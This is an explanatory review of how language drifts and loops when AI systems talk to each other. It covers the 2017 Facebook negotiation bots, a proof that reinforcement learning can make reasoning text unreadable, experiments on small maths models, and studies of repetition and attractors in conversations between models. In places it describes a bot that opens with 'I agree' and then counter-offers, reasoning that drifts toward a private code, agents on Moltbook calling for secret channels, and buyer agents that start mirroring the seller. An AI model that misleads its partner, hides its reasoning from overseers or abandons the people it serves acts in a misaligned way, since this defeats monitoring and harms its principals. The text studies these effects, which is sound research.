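Some words also came to be used differently. The bot that combined reward training with planning sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned a pattern from the human dialogues, where partners rarely go on negotiating after a message that begins this way. Starting with "I agree" could therefore make the partner more likely to accept the counter-offer.

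Both habits can develop even if the partner doesn't learn. The learner only has to find out where its partner differs from a person, as with the frozen listener in the picture game. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, made a similar point in Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal*, saying that practice against a simulated opponent helps only if the simulation is a good model of the opponent you will face.

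### The story of the invented language

The study became famous for a transcript that does not appear in the paper. One bot sends variations on "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The other replies "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" many more times. In July and August 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had invented their own language.

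The phrase came from Facebook, which announced the study in a blog post on 14 June. The post explained that updating both agents had led to divergence "as the agents developed their own language for negotiating". The paper itself mentions only the divergence. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) records that within two days Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic had written an article around what it called "a buried line" in Facebook's report.

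LaFrance published the transcript in a follow-up article, which Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* dates to 20 June. Nextgov's copy of the article, *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like*, presents the twelve lines as a negotiation that Facebook had observed. Lewis's slides confirm that the transcript is genuine. They show much of it as a result of training on reward through self-play, just before listing the frozen partner and the supervised updates as remedies. The transcript therefore comes from an early setup, not from the bots that negotiated with people.

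BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story grew. On 14 July, Fast Company's design site quoted two lines of the transcript and described the cause as a programming mistake. Other sites combined these lines with a public quarrel about AI between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and the "shut down" headlines followed between 30 July and 1 August. BOOM's timeline starts with the Fast Company article, but The Atlantic had published the transcript more than three weeks earlier.

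Lewis rejected the story in a statement to Snopes, saying that there had been no panic and that the project had continued. The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they stopped the experiments in which the English had deteriorated and changed the training. Some articles correcting the story made a smaller error, such as The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), which attributed the gibberish to a software bug that the researchers had fixed. The gibberish can be explained without a malfunction, because the training maximised the reward and, as Batra told Fast Company, that reward included nothing for sticking to English.

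It is less clear whether the gibberish meant anything. Batra suggested that repeating a word five times might mean wanting five of something. Kahn (2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*) accordingly translates "i i can i i i everything else" as a request for three items, leaving the rest to the partner. A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal.

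That is weak evidence for a code. A pool of two books, a hat and three balls can be split in only 24 ways, so even two players choosing at random would agree about 4% of the time, and players trained together could do much better by settling on a default split. The transcript also offers little support. One bot's position hardly changes, and several of its messages break off after "to", which suggests that the program cut them at a maximum length. In that case, the partner could learn nothing from the number of repetitions. The linguist Mark Liberman, writing on Language Log, compared the text to what Google Translate then produced from nonsense input. A simple experiment could have settled the question by changing the number of times "i" appears and checking whether the partner enters a different split, but the paper doesn't report one.

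The story resurfaced in early 2026, when posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to call for private channels or a secret language. Kahn points out that these agents ran on models whose weights no longer changed, so they were not learning a code from a reward. He suggests that they were imitating science fiction, human requests for private messages, and perhaps the 2017 coverage. Some of the evidence was also doubtful. Two of the most widely shared screenshots were traced to people marketing messaging apps, and a third showed a post that didn't exist.

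### A proof about reasoning text

The negotiation study covers one small system. Sullivan and Koller tried to establish more generally when training can cause drift. In their October 2026 paper, a single model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, with no partner. It is trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check the answer.

Their argument rests on four premises:

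- Drift is the KL divergence from human language to the model, taken over the reasoning and the answer together.
- The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reasoning has no effect on it.
- A reinforcement learning run is any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls. An imitation run is any sequence in which the cross-entropy on a fixed dataset never rises.
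- Texts have a maximum length, and people and models give every possible text at least some probability.

Theorem 1 states that drift in a reinforcement learning run has no upper limit. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Mixing more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, but it pushes the probability of every normal piece of reasoning toward zero and makes the divergence grow without limit.

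Theorem 2 states that drift under imitation is limited. If a model's cross-entropy on a fixed dataset never rises, the model can't move arbitrarily far from the dataset. It also can't move arbitrarily far from human language, because the distance between the dataset and human language is fixed. This holds even if the dataset isn't good English.

According to Theorem 3, any limit on drift also limits the reward. The best possible model always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this model is infinitely far from human language by the definition above. Mixing a little of it into the best model within a given limit on drift increases the reward, so the mixture must exceed that limit. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance.

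### Testing the argument

Sullivan and Koller note that the first theorem is about what reinforcement learning permits, not what it causes. They cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. Their definition of a run includes any jump that doesn't lower the reward, even one that no training algorithm would make.

The proof also treats the answer as independent of the reasoning, since the imaginary model gets the right answer after writing nonsense. A real network may need the reasoning to work out the answer. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, replacing a model's reasoning with text of similar length from another question lowered the probability of its original answer. So there is pressure on the reasoning, but only to be useful to the model that wrote it. A speaker whose listener is learning alongside it is in a similar position.

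The limit on drift under imitation can be too high to be useful. The formula in the proof includes the largest ratio between a text's probability among people and its probability in the dataset. If a text has 100 words and each is half as likely in the dataset as among people, that ratio is 2 to the power of 100, or about 10^30. The true limit may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't show that imitation keeps drift small in practice. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular imitation run could drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

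The conclusion that readability costs performance has a more basic problem, because the definition counts confidence as drift. Suppose everyone solves a sum with the same plain working, and then 90% of people write the correct answer, 7, while 10% slip and write 8. Three models copy the working exactly and differ only in how often they write 7:

| Probability of writing 7 | Expected reward | Drift in nats |
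|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999999 | 1.06 |

The model's drift grows without limit as the model approaches certainty, even though a person would find none of its sentences odd. The theorem holds for this model, but limiting the drift would only cause the model to make more mistakes.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They consider a model working on a problem so hard that people usually get it wrong. If the model wrote the same faulty reasoning as people and then gave the right answer, the reasoning could no longer mean what it appeared to mean. That is a fair point about such a model, but a model could also write correct reasoning in clear English, as a good teacher would. This would count as drift too, because people rarely write it. The proof doesn't rule out such a solution, but the theorem doesn't show whether one exists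 for a given problem or whether training would find it.

The paper acknowledges that it does not test this theorem experimentally. It cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that mixed languages during training. Penalizing this made the text more readable but the model less accurate. The result fits the paper's conclusion, but it is a single case, and the paper expresses doubt that mixing languages is really drift.

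### Small models and school maths

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, to find out when drift happens in practice. They predicted that reinforcement learning would cause drift if a model had to discover new behaviour, but not if it only had to use an ability it already had. They trained each model by imitation and by reinforcement learning, with five random starts per method, for 30 runs in total.

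They could not directly measure the divergence from human language, so they measured how easily other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models, which did not see the question, then guessed the writer's answer. A guess counted as correct if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong.

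The last two columns show the area under the curve of the difference between the methods. A negative number means the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. These are areas, so −0.24 doesn't mean that readers guessed 24 percentage points fewer answers.

| Model | Accuracy after imitation | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Difference, best versions | Difference, versions of similar accuracy |
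|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The results match the prediction. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen often solved the problem but then made up new ones and kept going, so its last answer was wrong. Around two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after solving the problem. Llama and Gemma could solve almost nothing at first and had more to learn.

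Comparing versions with similar accuracy matters because a model that makes more mistakes could be harder to follow for that reason alone. Other explanations remain. The readers were small language models (about 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters), and they may have found the imitation runs' style more familiar because it was copied from the dataset's solutions. Qwen was the only model that could already do the task, and it also differs from the others in size and training data. Three models and one dataset aren't enough to separate these factors.

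The drift was also mild. In one problem, a dog groomer charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. After reinforcement learning, Llama wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" and still reached the correct answer of $70. It had confused the price of the grooming with the price of the dog, but this didn't affect the arithmetic, so the reward was the same. This is much closer to the ignored word in the two-button game than to the transcript from Facebook. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their models' output never became as illegible as the reasoning of some leading models.

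In another test, models from different runs read each other's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, models trained by reinforcement learning understood each other less well than models trained by imitation (differences of −0.17 and −0.09). The runs had apparently drifted in different directions, although they shared a starting model and a dataset. For Qwen the difference was +0.56, so its runs seem to have grown more alike.

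### From reasoning to dialogue

Parts of this argument carry over to conversations. If two bots both learn, and only the final deal earns points, the pair can be treated as a single system, with their messages in place of its reasoning. The messages then only need to be useful to the two bots. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) argues that if a model's own reasoning drifts toward a private code, messages between agents face the same pressure. Sullivan and Koller's experiments don't test this, since none of their models had a partner.

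The analogy is weaker with a frozen partner. The listener has not adapted to the speaker, so nonsense usually lowers the score. If the listener learned from human text, this can be enough to keep the messages readable, as with the speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained to be both brief and successful. They found similar trends with a second model family, Pixtral, but checked those results only with a simulated listener.

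Even with a frozen partner, drift as Sullivan and Koller define it has no limit. In each situation, the speaker can learn to send only the message that works best on that partner. The probability of everything else a person might have said then approaches zero, and the divergence grows without bound, even if the one remaining message is excellent English. The conversation loses variety, as partly happened with the negotiating bots that kept rephrasing one demand.

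Theorem 2 guarantees its limit for imitation only if the cross-entropy on the dataset never rises, and adding human text to the training doesn't ensure that. Lewis and colleagues made one supervised update for every four reinforcement learning updates, but perplexity on human messages still rose from 5.47 to 5.86, so the guarantee would not have covered their bot. The bot could nevertheless hold a conversation with people, most of whom did not realise they were negotiating with a machine.

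## Repetition and loops across turns

The negotiating bots that kept rephrasing one demand learned to do so from a reward, but two models with fixed weights can also start repeating themselves within a few messages, even if every sentence is good English. Perplexity is little help in detecting this repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and so scores well.

### Kinds of repetition

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) sorts a chatbot's repetition by whether the earlier copy appears in the same message, in one of the chatbot's earlier messages, or in one of its partner's messages. Conversations between models also show farewells that never end and paraphrases that add nothing, two patterns not named in this scheme. The examples below are invented.

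| Kind | Example | Useful counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Within a message | "I'd like the hat and the hat and the hat." | "No, no, the red hat." |
| Own earlier message | "I'd like the hat" in every turn | The same demand with a new reason |
| Partner's message | Answering "I'd like the hat" with "I'd like the hat" | "So you want the hat?" |
| Endless farewell | "Bye!", "Take care!", "See you!", "Bye!" | One goodbye each |
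| Empty paraphrase | "That's a fair split", then "What a fair division" | A summary that lets the partner correct a mistake |

See and colleagues had crowd workers chat with 28 versions of a small recurrent chatbot for six turns each. Without any control, the bot's worst kind of repetition by far was repeating its own earlier messages. The workers gave the best ratings to a version that reused its own word pairs less often than people do.

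Agents in quite different systems get stuck exchanging farewells or thanks. Each reply is reasonable in itself, because the most natural answer to a goodbye is another goodbye. In *From Text to Motion* (2023), long conversations among GPT-4 agents settled into everyone saying "good-bye" until a human intervened. In *MARG* (2024), a system in which several agents review scientific papers, the loop began once the work was finished. The lead agent thanked the others, they said you're welcome, and it thanked them for their replies. These exchanges typically ended in identical messages.

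Empty paraphrase is harder to spot than exact repetition because the words keep changing. In a debate about school uniforms that Ko and Geiping recorded, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini stopped arguing and took turns praising each other's contributions in new words.

### Repetition that helps

People repeat things for good reasons. A negotiator who says "so two hats for me" is checking the deal, and one who repeats a demand may be refusing to give in. Shorthand such as "the dinosaur" only works because both partners keep using it. Repetition is useful when it gives the partner something to act on, such as a chance to correct an error or a clear sign that an offer has failed, and becomes a problem when the conversation would lose nothing without it.

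Counting repeated words can't distinguish harmful repetition from useful repetition. When See and colleagues penalised word pairs that the bot had already used, the bot also asked fewer questions, because the penalty applied to pairs such as "do you" and "what is". At a setting meant to put a question in every message, only about 80% of messages contained one. *Measuring Conversational Fluidity in Automated Dialogue Agents* (2019) compared counts of repeated word sequences with human ratings and found almost no correlation (−0.09 to 0.07). The effects of harmful and useful repetition may have cancelled each other out, though a crude measure could produce the same result.

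Conversation partners also come to share grammar. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, tested whether models do this as people do. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B talk to copies of themselves in different styles, such as "poetic and evocative" or "hesitant and unsure". The 17 styles made 136 pairs for each model, and every pair discussed what makes a day a good day.

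The researchers split each conversation into two halves and broke the sentences into grammar rules, such as a verb followed by two noun phrases. For each rule in the second half, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half, then did the same for a random speaker from a different conversation. If partners adapt to each other, the rule should appear more often in the real partner's first half than in the random speaker's. They removed structures with identical wording so that copied phrases could not produce the effect.

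For GPT-4o, the odds for a rule of average frequency were about 22% higher with the real partner, compared with about 26% higher in 650 telephone conversations between people. For Llama, the paper gives a coefficient of 0.364 (about 44% higher) in the text but 0.505 (about 66% higher) in the table. In another set of conversations that paired two of the styles, the speakers' grammar kept growing more alike throughout.

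Kandra and colleagues do not conclude that models adapt for the same reasons as people. A model conditions every word on the exact text of the conversation, and this alone could explain the adaptation. Either way, the speakers reuse a sentence pattern with new content, so the conversation can still advance.

The researchers excluded 12 of the 136 GPT-4o conversations and one Llama conversation from the analysis because they got stuck. One pair exchanged farewells such as "Till next time!" and "See you soon!". In another conversation, two copies with the same style kept agreeing that action matters, with lines such as "Correct. It's crucial for progress."

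Agents can also adapt to each other too much. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations between agents with assigned roles, mostly in commercial transactions. Agents abandoned their role and mirrored their partner in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and setting. The mirroring tended to appear after seven or more agent turns. A buyer's agent that starts to speak like the seller is no use to the buyer, even if the conversation flows well and repeats no sentences.

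### An early attempt to break the loops

Copies of a chatbot talking to each other fell into loops before today's chat models existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent network that had learned to reply by imitating about 80 million pairs of lines from film and television subtitles. The network received only the two previous messages as input.

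In one example, a speaker asks where its partner is going, and the partner says it is going to the restroom. The first speaker replies "See you later", and both speakers repeat that line from then on. In another, a question about age leads one speaker to say "I don't know what you are talking about". The other answers "You don't know what you are saying", and the two sentences alternate until the transcript ends.

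Li and colleagues blame the training objective. A bot trained by imitation learns to predict the next line, regardless of how that line affects the rest of the conversation. Vague replies are common in the subtitles and fit almost any context, so the bot gives them high probabilities. The objective also does not account for repetition. In the second example, they identify the first "I don't know what you are talking about" as the bad move, since it gives the partner no way to continue.

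Both examples came from a version of the bot that already had some protection against dull replies. It generated candidate replies and ranked them by two probabilities, the probability of the reply given the previous message and the probability of the previous message given the reply. "I don't know" could follow almost any message, so it is poor evidence of what came before and scores low on the second probability. The ranking lengthened conversations but did not prevent loops.

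The researchers then trained this version with reinforcement learning. Their reward had three parts and scored every message, unlike the reward in the negotiation game, which depended only on the final deal. In the formulas below, a is the new message and p is a probability from the original imitation model.

**Ease of answering.** A message should not invite a dull reply. The researchers listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and calculated

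r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/length of s) log p(s | a),

where the sum runs over the eight replies s. If the words of these replies have a typical probability of 0.5 after the message, r₁ is about 0.69. If the typical probability is 0.1, r₁ is about 2.30.

**Information flow.** A speaker should not repeat itself. The network turns each message into a vector, h for the speaker's previous message and h′ for the new one, and the reward is

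r₂ = −log cos(h, h′).

The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Two identical messages have a cosine of 1 and earn 0, the lowest possible value, while a cosine of 0.5 earns about 0.69. The formula is undefined if the cosine is zero or negative.

**Coherence.** The first two parts could reward a strange message that is new and hard to answer dully. The third part therefore measures how well the message fits the conversation:

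r₃ = (1/length of a) log p(a | previous two messages) + (1/length of q) log p_back(q | a).

Here q is the partner's last message, and p_back comes from a model trained to predict the previous message from the reply. Both logarithms are negative, so values closer to zero are better. Because the probabilities come from models trained to imitate human dialogue, this part also discourages ungrammatical text.

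The total reward was 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃.

Li and colleagues trained a dialogue model by having two virtual agents talk to each other. They took 10 million subtitle lines and kept the 800,000 least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about", so that conversations opened with lines that were easier to answer. The program generated five candidate replies at each step. Conversations had two messages at first and up to five later. Longer ones needed too much computation because the number of branches grows exponentially. Training used the total reward over the conversation, so the reward for a message also depended on what followed it.

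### Longer conversations, longer cycles

To test the result, the researchers started conversations from 1,000 new lines. A conversation ended when a speaker gave one of eight dull replies, or when two successive messages by the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words. Every conversation also had to stop before eight turns. The diversity scores below are the number of different words, or word pairs, divided by the total number of words in the bot's replies.

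| Bot | Average turns | Different words | Different word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 |
| With ranking of candidates | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 |

Training penalised dull replies and repetition, the same two events that end a conversation in the test, so some gain in length was to be expected. The diversity scores and human judgments are better evidence. Judges compared 200 simulated five-turn conversations and preferred the reinforcement-learning bot in 72% of cases and the ranking bot in 12%. For single replies, judges rated the two bots almost equally on quality (40% against 36%) but found the reinforcement-learning bot's messages easier to answer (52% against 23%), partly because it had learned to end messages with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?"

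Training delayed the loops but did not remove them. In the sample conversations that Li and colleagues chose to show, the trained bot also says "I don't know what you are talking about", but later than the untrained one. Another conversation falls into a longer cycle. One speaker says its name is Daniel, the partner asks how old it is, and it answers "Twelve. What's your name?" The partner says it is also called Daniel and is then asked its age. The same three messages keep repeating, with the speakers swapping lines each time.

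The information-flow term can't detect this cycle, because it compares a message only with the speaker's previous one. Each speaker goes through all three lines before repeating any, so its successive messages always differ. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the short history that the bot reads. If a bot reads only the last two messages and always picks the highest-ranked reply, the loop can never end once the same pair of messages recurs, because the same input always produces the same output.

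Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, reward a much larger model for not reusing word pairs from its own previous message. This still compares only successive messages, so a bot could cycle through the three lines about Daniel forever and earn most of the reward.

### Why repetition strengthens itself

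Li and colleagues explain why a dull reply is likely in the first place, but not why it becomes more likely each time it appears. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured that effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*, using a transformer with 750 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles. When the model always picked the most likely word, it often got stuck repeating one sentence. After a passage about a lunar crater, for instance, it kept generating the statement that the South Crater lies "on the southern edge of the northern highlands".

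The researchers took a sentence, repeated it up to 100 times, and fed the result to the model. For each copy, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each word. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random words.

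A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its words. With more copies, the average probability rose almost continuously and then levelled off. This happened even with random strings, so the sentence doesn't have to make sense. The effect was stronger for ordinary sentences, which had a higher probability at the start. A model's own writing consists of words to which it assigns high probability, so it is especially prone to this effect.

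Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut: if the last few words have occurred before, it predicts the word that followed them then. This is often right in human text, where names and set phrases recur. But people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row (about 0.02% of the time in the Wikipedia articles), so the shortcut fails when it leads the model to copy whole sentences. The study does not establish what in the network or in language itself produces the shortcut.

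The measurements concern single words, but a loop requires the model to repeat every word of a message. If a message has ten words and the model gives each a probability of 0.93 as it repeats them, it reproduces the whole message about half the time. At 0.97 per word, this rises to about 74%, and at 0.99 to about 90%. A small rise in the probability of each word can therefore turn an occasional repeat into a stable loop. Fewer words have to match in a short message, so at 0.93 per word a model would repeat a three-word goodbye about 80% of the time.

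This may help explain a result from Kandra and colleagues, who also had each style talk to itself. They excluded four of GPT-4o's 17 styles because those conversations ended in repeating patterns. The instructions for these four asked for "no-nonsense", "crisp", "bold" or "understated" language, and most called for short or direct sentences. Llama did not have this problem with the same instructions, so brevity can't be the whole explanation.

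Drawing words at random makes it easier to leave a loop. When a model always picked the most likely next word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 1.1% in human text. When it drew from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to 90%, the share fell to 1.4%. However, these texts were only 100 tokens long, and a single model wrote each one alone.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that many newer models avoid such loops, but that reasoning models loop in new ways, for instance by reasoning in circles. In its own experiments, agents with access to email, chat and files could still get caught in conversations that used up resources without ending.

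### When a loop ends

Self-reinforcement changes the expected length of a loop. If each new turn in a looping conversation either continues the loop or breaks it for good, the chance that the loop survives several turns is the product of the chances that it continues at each one.

If a loop always has a 0.75 chance of continuing for another turn, it lasts at least n more turns with probability 0.75ⁿ. This probability shrinks toward zero as n grows, so every loop eventually ends, after three more repetitions on average.

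Now suppose that every repetition halves the chance of escape. The loop continues with a probability of 0.5 at first, then 0.75, then 0.875, and so on. The chance that it never ends is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16)… ≈ 0.289.

About 29% of loops last forever. Half of all loops break at the first turn and another 12.5% at the second, but a loop that survives ten turns has less than a 0.1% chance of ever ending.

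A loop can become more likely to continue with each turn and still be certain to end eventually. If the chance of escape falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, the loop survives n turns with probability 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero. A loop has a nonzero chance of lasting forever only if the chances of escape add up to a finite number, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … does.

The ceiling that Xu and colleagues measured affects how long loops last. If the chance of a loop continuing levels off below 1, every loop eventually ends, but some may outlast the experiment. In the last row below, the chance follows the halving rule until it reaches 0.95 and then stays there.

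| Chance of continuing | Still looping after 5 turns | After 10 turns | After 50 turns | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.75 | 24% | 6% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, … | 30% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| The same, but at most 0.95 | 29% | 23% | 3% | 0% |

After ten turns, the two rising sequences are hard to tell apart. An experiment that stops at 20 turns can show that loops persist, but not that they are permanent.

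A sampling setting meant to exclude unlikely words can make a loop permanent, even when the model still gives another word some chance. Suppose the model gives the repeated word a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1. A temperature of 0.7 raises the repeated word's probability to about 0.96. If the program then chooses only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, that set contains just the repeated word, and the program picks it every time.

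### Two base models left to talk

Maiti and colleagues used these settings for Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, both base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as chat assistants. The 50 conversations each began with a different sentence, ten from each of five sources: GPT-4o, Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers and novels. Each model wrote 25 messages.

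The researchers read the transcripts and found that 35 of the 50 conversations ended in a loop. Once a phrase began to repeat, both models usually kept repeating it until the last message. Some loops began early and others only near the end, and they occurred with sentences from every source. The 95% confidence interval for the loop rate is about 56% to 81%.

One conversation started from a remark about train stations at night. The models wrote about the atmosphere of stations, then about coffee shops in several American cities, and finally wrote "I like to go to the local grocery store" and repeated the sentence with the pharmacy, the post office, the library, the bank and so on. The other 15 conversations did not loop, but some wandered far from the subject, and a few suddenly turned into computer code or columns of numbers.

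Maiti and colleagues also used a rule to detect loops automatically. They measured the distance between each message and the one before it in four ways, based on meaning, shared words, shared word sequences and coherence. The rule marked a conversation as looping if a distance stayed below a fixed cutoff for three messages in a row. Distance in meaning gave the clearest signal.

Requiring three steps prevents a single echo or confirmation from counting as a loop. But the researchers chose the cutoffs by comparing them with conversations they had already labelled by hand, and they give no error rate on new ones. The rule would also miss the conversation about Daniel, where neighbouring messages always differ and the repetition appears only three messages later.

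The setup limits how far the 70% figure generalizes to other systems. A base model continues a message rather than answering it, so a list of local shops naturally leads to more local shops. The 50-token limit often cut messages off mid-sentence, and the other model then completed the sentence. The models had no instructions, roles or goals to guide the conversation.

Each model also read only the other's last message, so it could not detect that the same list had already gone on for ten turns. This also kept those ten turns of repetition out of its input. A message of 50 tokens has room for only about half a dozen copies of a sentence such as "I like to go to the local bank", so the pressure to repeat could not keep growing with the transcript. A longer history could let a model detect the loop, or it could strengthen the loop by adding more copies. The study does not test which effect is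 stronger.

It also did not have one model continue its own text for the same length. The loops may therefore have little to do with conversation, since the model Xu and colleagues studied repeated itself without a partner.

The chat models in the study by Kandra and colleagues received the whole conversation as input and looped much less often, in 9% of cases for GPT-4o and under 1% for Llama 3 8B. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the longer history alone. Chat training, assigned styles and a set topic could each have reduced looping, and a different definition of a loop could also have lowered the measured rate.

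### Loops in spoken conversation

In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) tested self-reinforcement in dialogue using speech models that listen and speak at the same time. These models produce output many times a second, even while only listening, and all of it becomes part of their input. Within minutes, their context fills with silence and small responses such as "yeah" and "okay".

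The researchers tested five models. In 40 runs per model, they played the model one side of a recorded human conversation for up to an hour. In another 40 runs per model, the model talked for up to 20 minutes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a synthetic voice. They counted a run as repetitive if at least 30% of the four-word sequences were repeats in each of two successive 32-word stretches.

| Model | Repetitive runs with a recording | Repetitive runs with a live partner |
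|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Moshi | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| BayLing-Duplex | 22 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lychee-FD | 15 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

These numbers come from the text the models produce alongside their speech. When Kim and colleagues transcribed the audio of the recorded-conversation runs, all 40 were repetitive for both PersonaPlex and Moshi. Raon-SpeechChat's lack of repetition is only limited evidence in its favor, because it ran out of context after about five minutes with the recordings.

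Three of the models repeated themselves less in live conversation than with recordings, possibly because the live partner was instructed to react to repetition by saying something like "wait, what?" or changing the subject, which a recording can't do. For Moshi, the shorter live sessions are another possible explanation, since its loops with recordings began after almost 20 minutes on average. Session length explains less for BayLing-Duplex and Lychee-FD, which reached their context limits before 20 minutes in both tests. BayLing-Duplex also produced gibberish and long silences in every live session, so a lack of repetition doesn't mean that the conversation went well.

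The words that dominated the loops were mostly short and common, such as "of", "then" and "you". In PersonaPlex, the main word of a loop was usually already becoming more frequent before the loop began. This fits self-reinforcement, but other causes, such as a topic that requires the word, could produce the same pattern.

For PersonaPlex and Moshi, the researchers therefore chose 20 conversations that would later become repetitive and went back to a point at least 30 seconds before that happened. They forced the model to say "purple", which had not come up in the previous two minutes, between 0 and 32 times. They then let the model speak freely for 20 seconds and counted how often it said "purple".

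With no insertions, neither model said "purple" at all. In PersonaPlex, its share of all words rose steeply up to four insertions and reached 28.4% after 32. In Moshi, it stayed below 10% however often the researchers had inserted it. Since the researchers chose the word, the topic can't explain why it came back, so repetition in the context does cause further repetition. But the test covered only the next 20 seconds, which is too short to tell whether "purple" would have faded or taken over. It also used only conversations that were already heading for a loop, where the effect may be stronger than usual.

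These loops have causes besides self-reinforcement. PersonaPlex and Moshi keep about four minutes of conversation in memory and discard the oldest entries as new ones arrive. When the researchers prevented only Moshi's first entry from being discarded, repetitive runs fell from 26 to 4 out of 40, although nothing discouraged the model from reusing words. Losing that entry also led to gibberish and silence. A model in this state may start to loop more easily, and its own repeated words then help keep the loop going.

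## Where conversations between copies of a chat model end up

Conversations can end in similar ways even when they don't repeat the same words. Some researchers claim that conversations between copies of a given chat model tend to end in the same style or on the same topic, however they started. For example, two copies of one model might end by thanking each other, and two copies of another by analysing their own conversation. Researchers often call such an end state an attractor, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems.

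### What an attractor is

A dynamical system is anything whose next state depends on its current one. An attractor is a region of states that the system enters from many starting points and then stays in. The starting points that lead to an attractor are called its basin of attraction.

For example, take a number x that changes at each step by the rule

next x = 6 + a(x − 6).

If a is 0.5, each step halves the distance to 6. Starting from 10, x moves to 8, 7 and 6.5, and starting from 2 it moves to 4, 5 and 5.5. Here 6 is an attractor, and every number is in its basin. If a is 1.1, the distance grows by 10% at each step, so x moves away from 6 unless it starts exactly there. Other systems have several attractors, and the starting point determines which one they reach. An attractor can also be a cycle of states that the system repeats.

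The state of a conversation is everything the models have read so far. The transcript only gets longer, so the conversation never returns to an earlier state, and researchers instead track a summary of each message, such as its style or meaning. If a style is an attractor, conversations that begin differently should reach it, stay there, and return to it after a disturbance.

### Debates on twenty topics

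Ko and Geiping looked for such end states in 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including zoos, the death penalty and tuition-free college. They told both speakers that they were in an online discussion forum, and gave one reasons to support a view and the other reasons to oppose it. Some debates were between copies of one model, and others were between different models.

The researchers used an embedding model to convert each message into 384 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They then subtracted the average for the topic, so that messages about zoos would not stand apart just because they mention animals. They treated the numbers for the last message as the debate's endpoint. In debates between copies, the messages started in a shared region and moved apart over the turns, and each model's endpoints fell in a separate region.

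In the transcripts, GPT-4o mini moved from discussing regulation to repeating lines such as "I appreciate the collaborative spirit". Nvidia's Nemotron repeated slogans word for word. Claude Haiku 4.5 began by qualifying its partner's arguments and later interrupted the debate to analyse the pattern it had fallen into.

To measure how distinct the regions are, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score for each model A:

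S(A) = d²(A, nearest other model) / W(A).

W(A), the spread of A's endpoints, is their average squared distance from their centre. The numerator is the average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of whichever other model makes this average smallest. The last column below is the spread across topics at the final turn divided by the spread at the first turn, so a value under 1 means that debates on different topics became more alike.

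| Model | Separation score | Final spread / initial spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns only) | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 |
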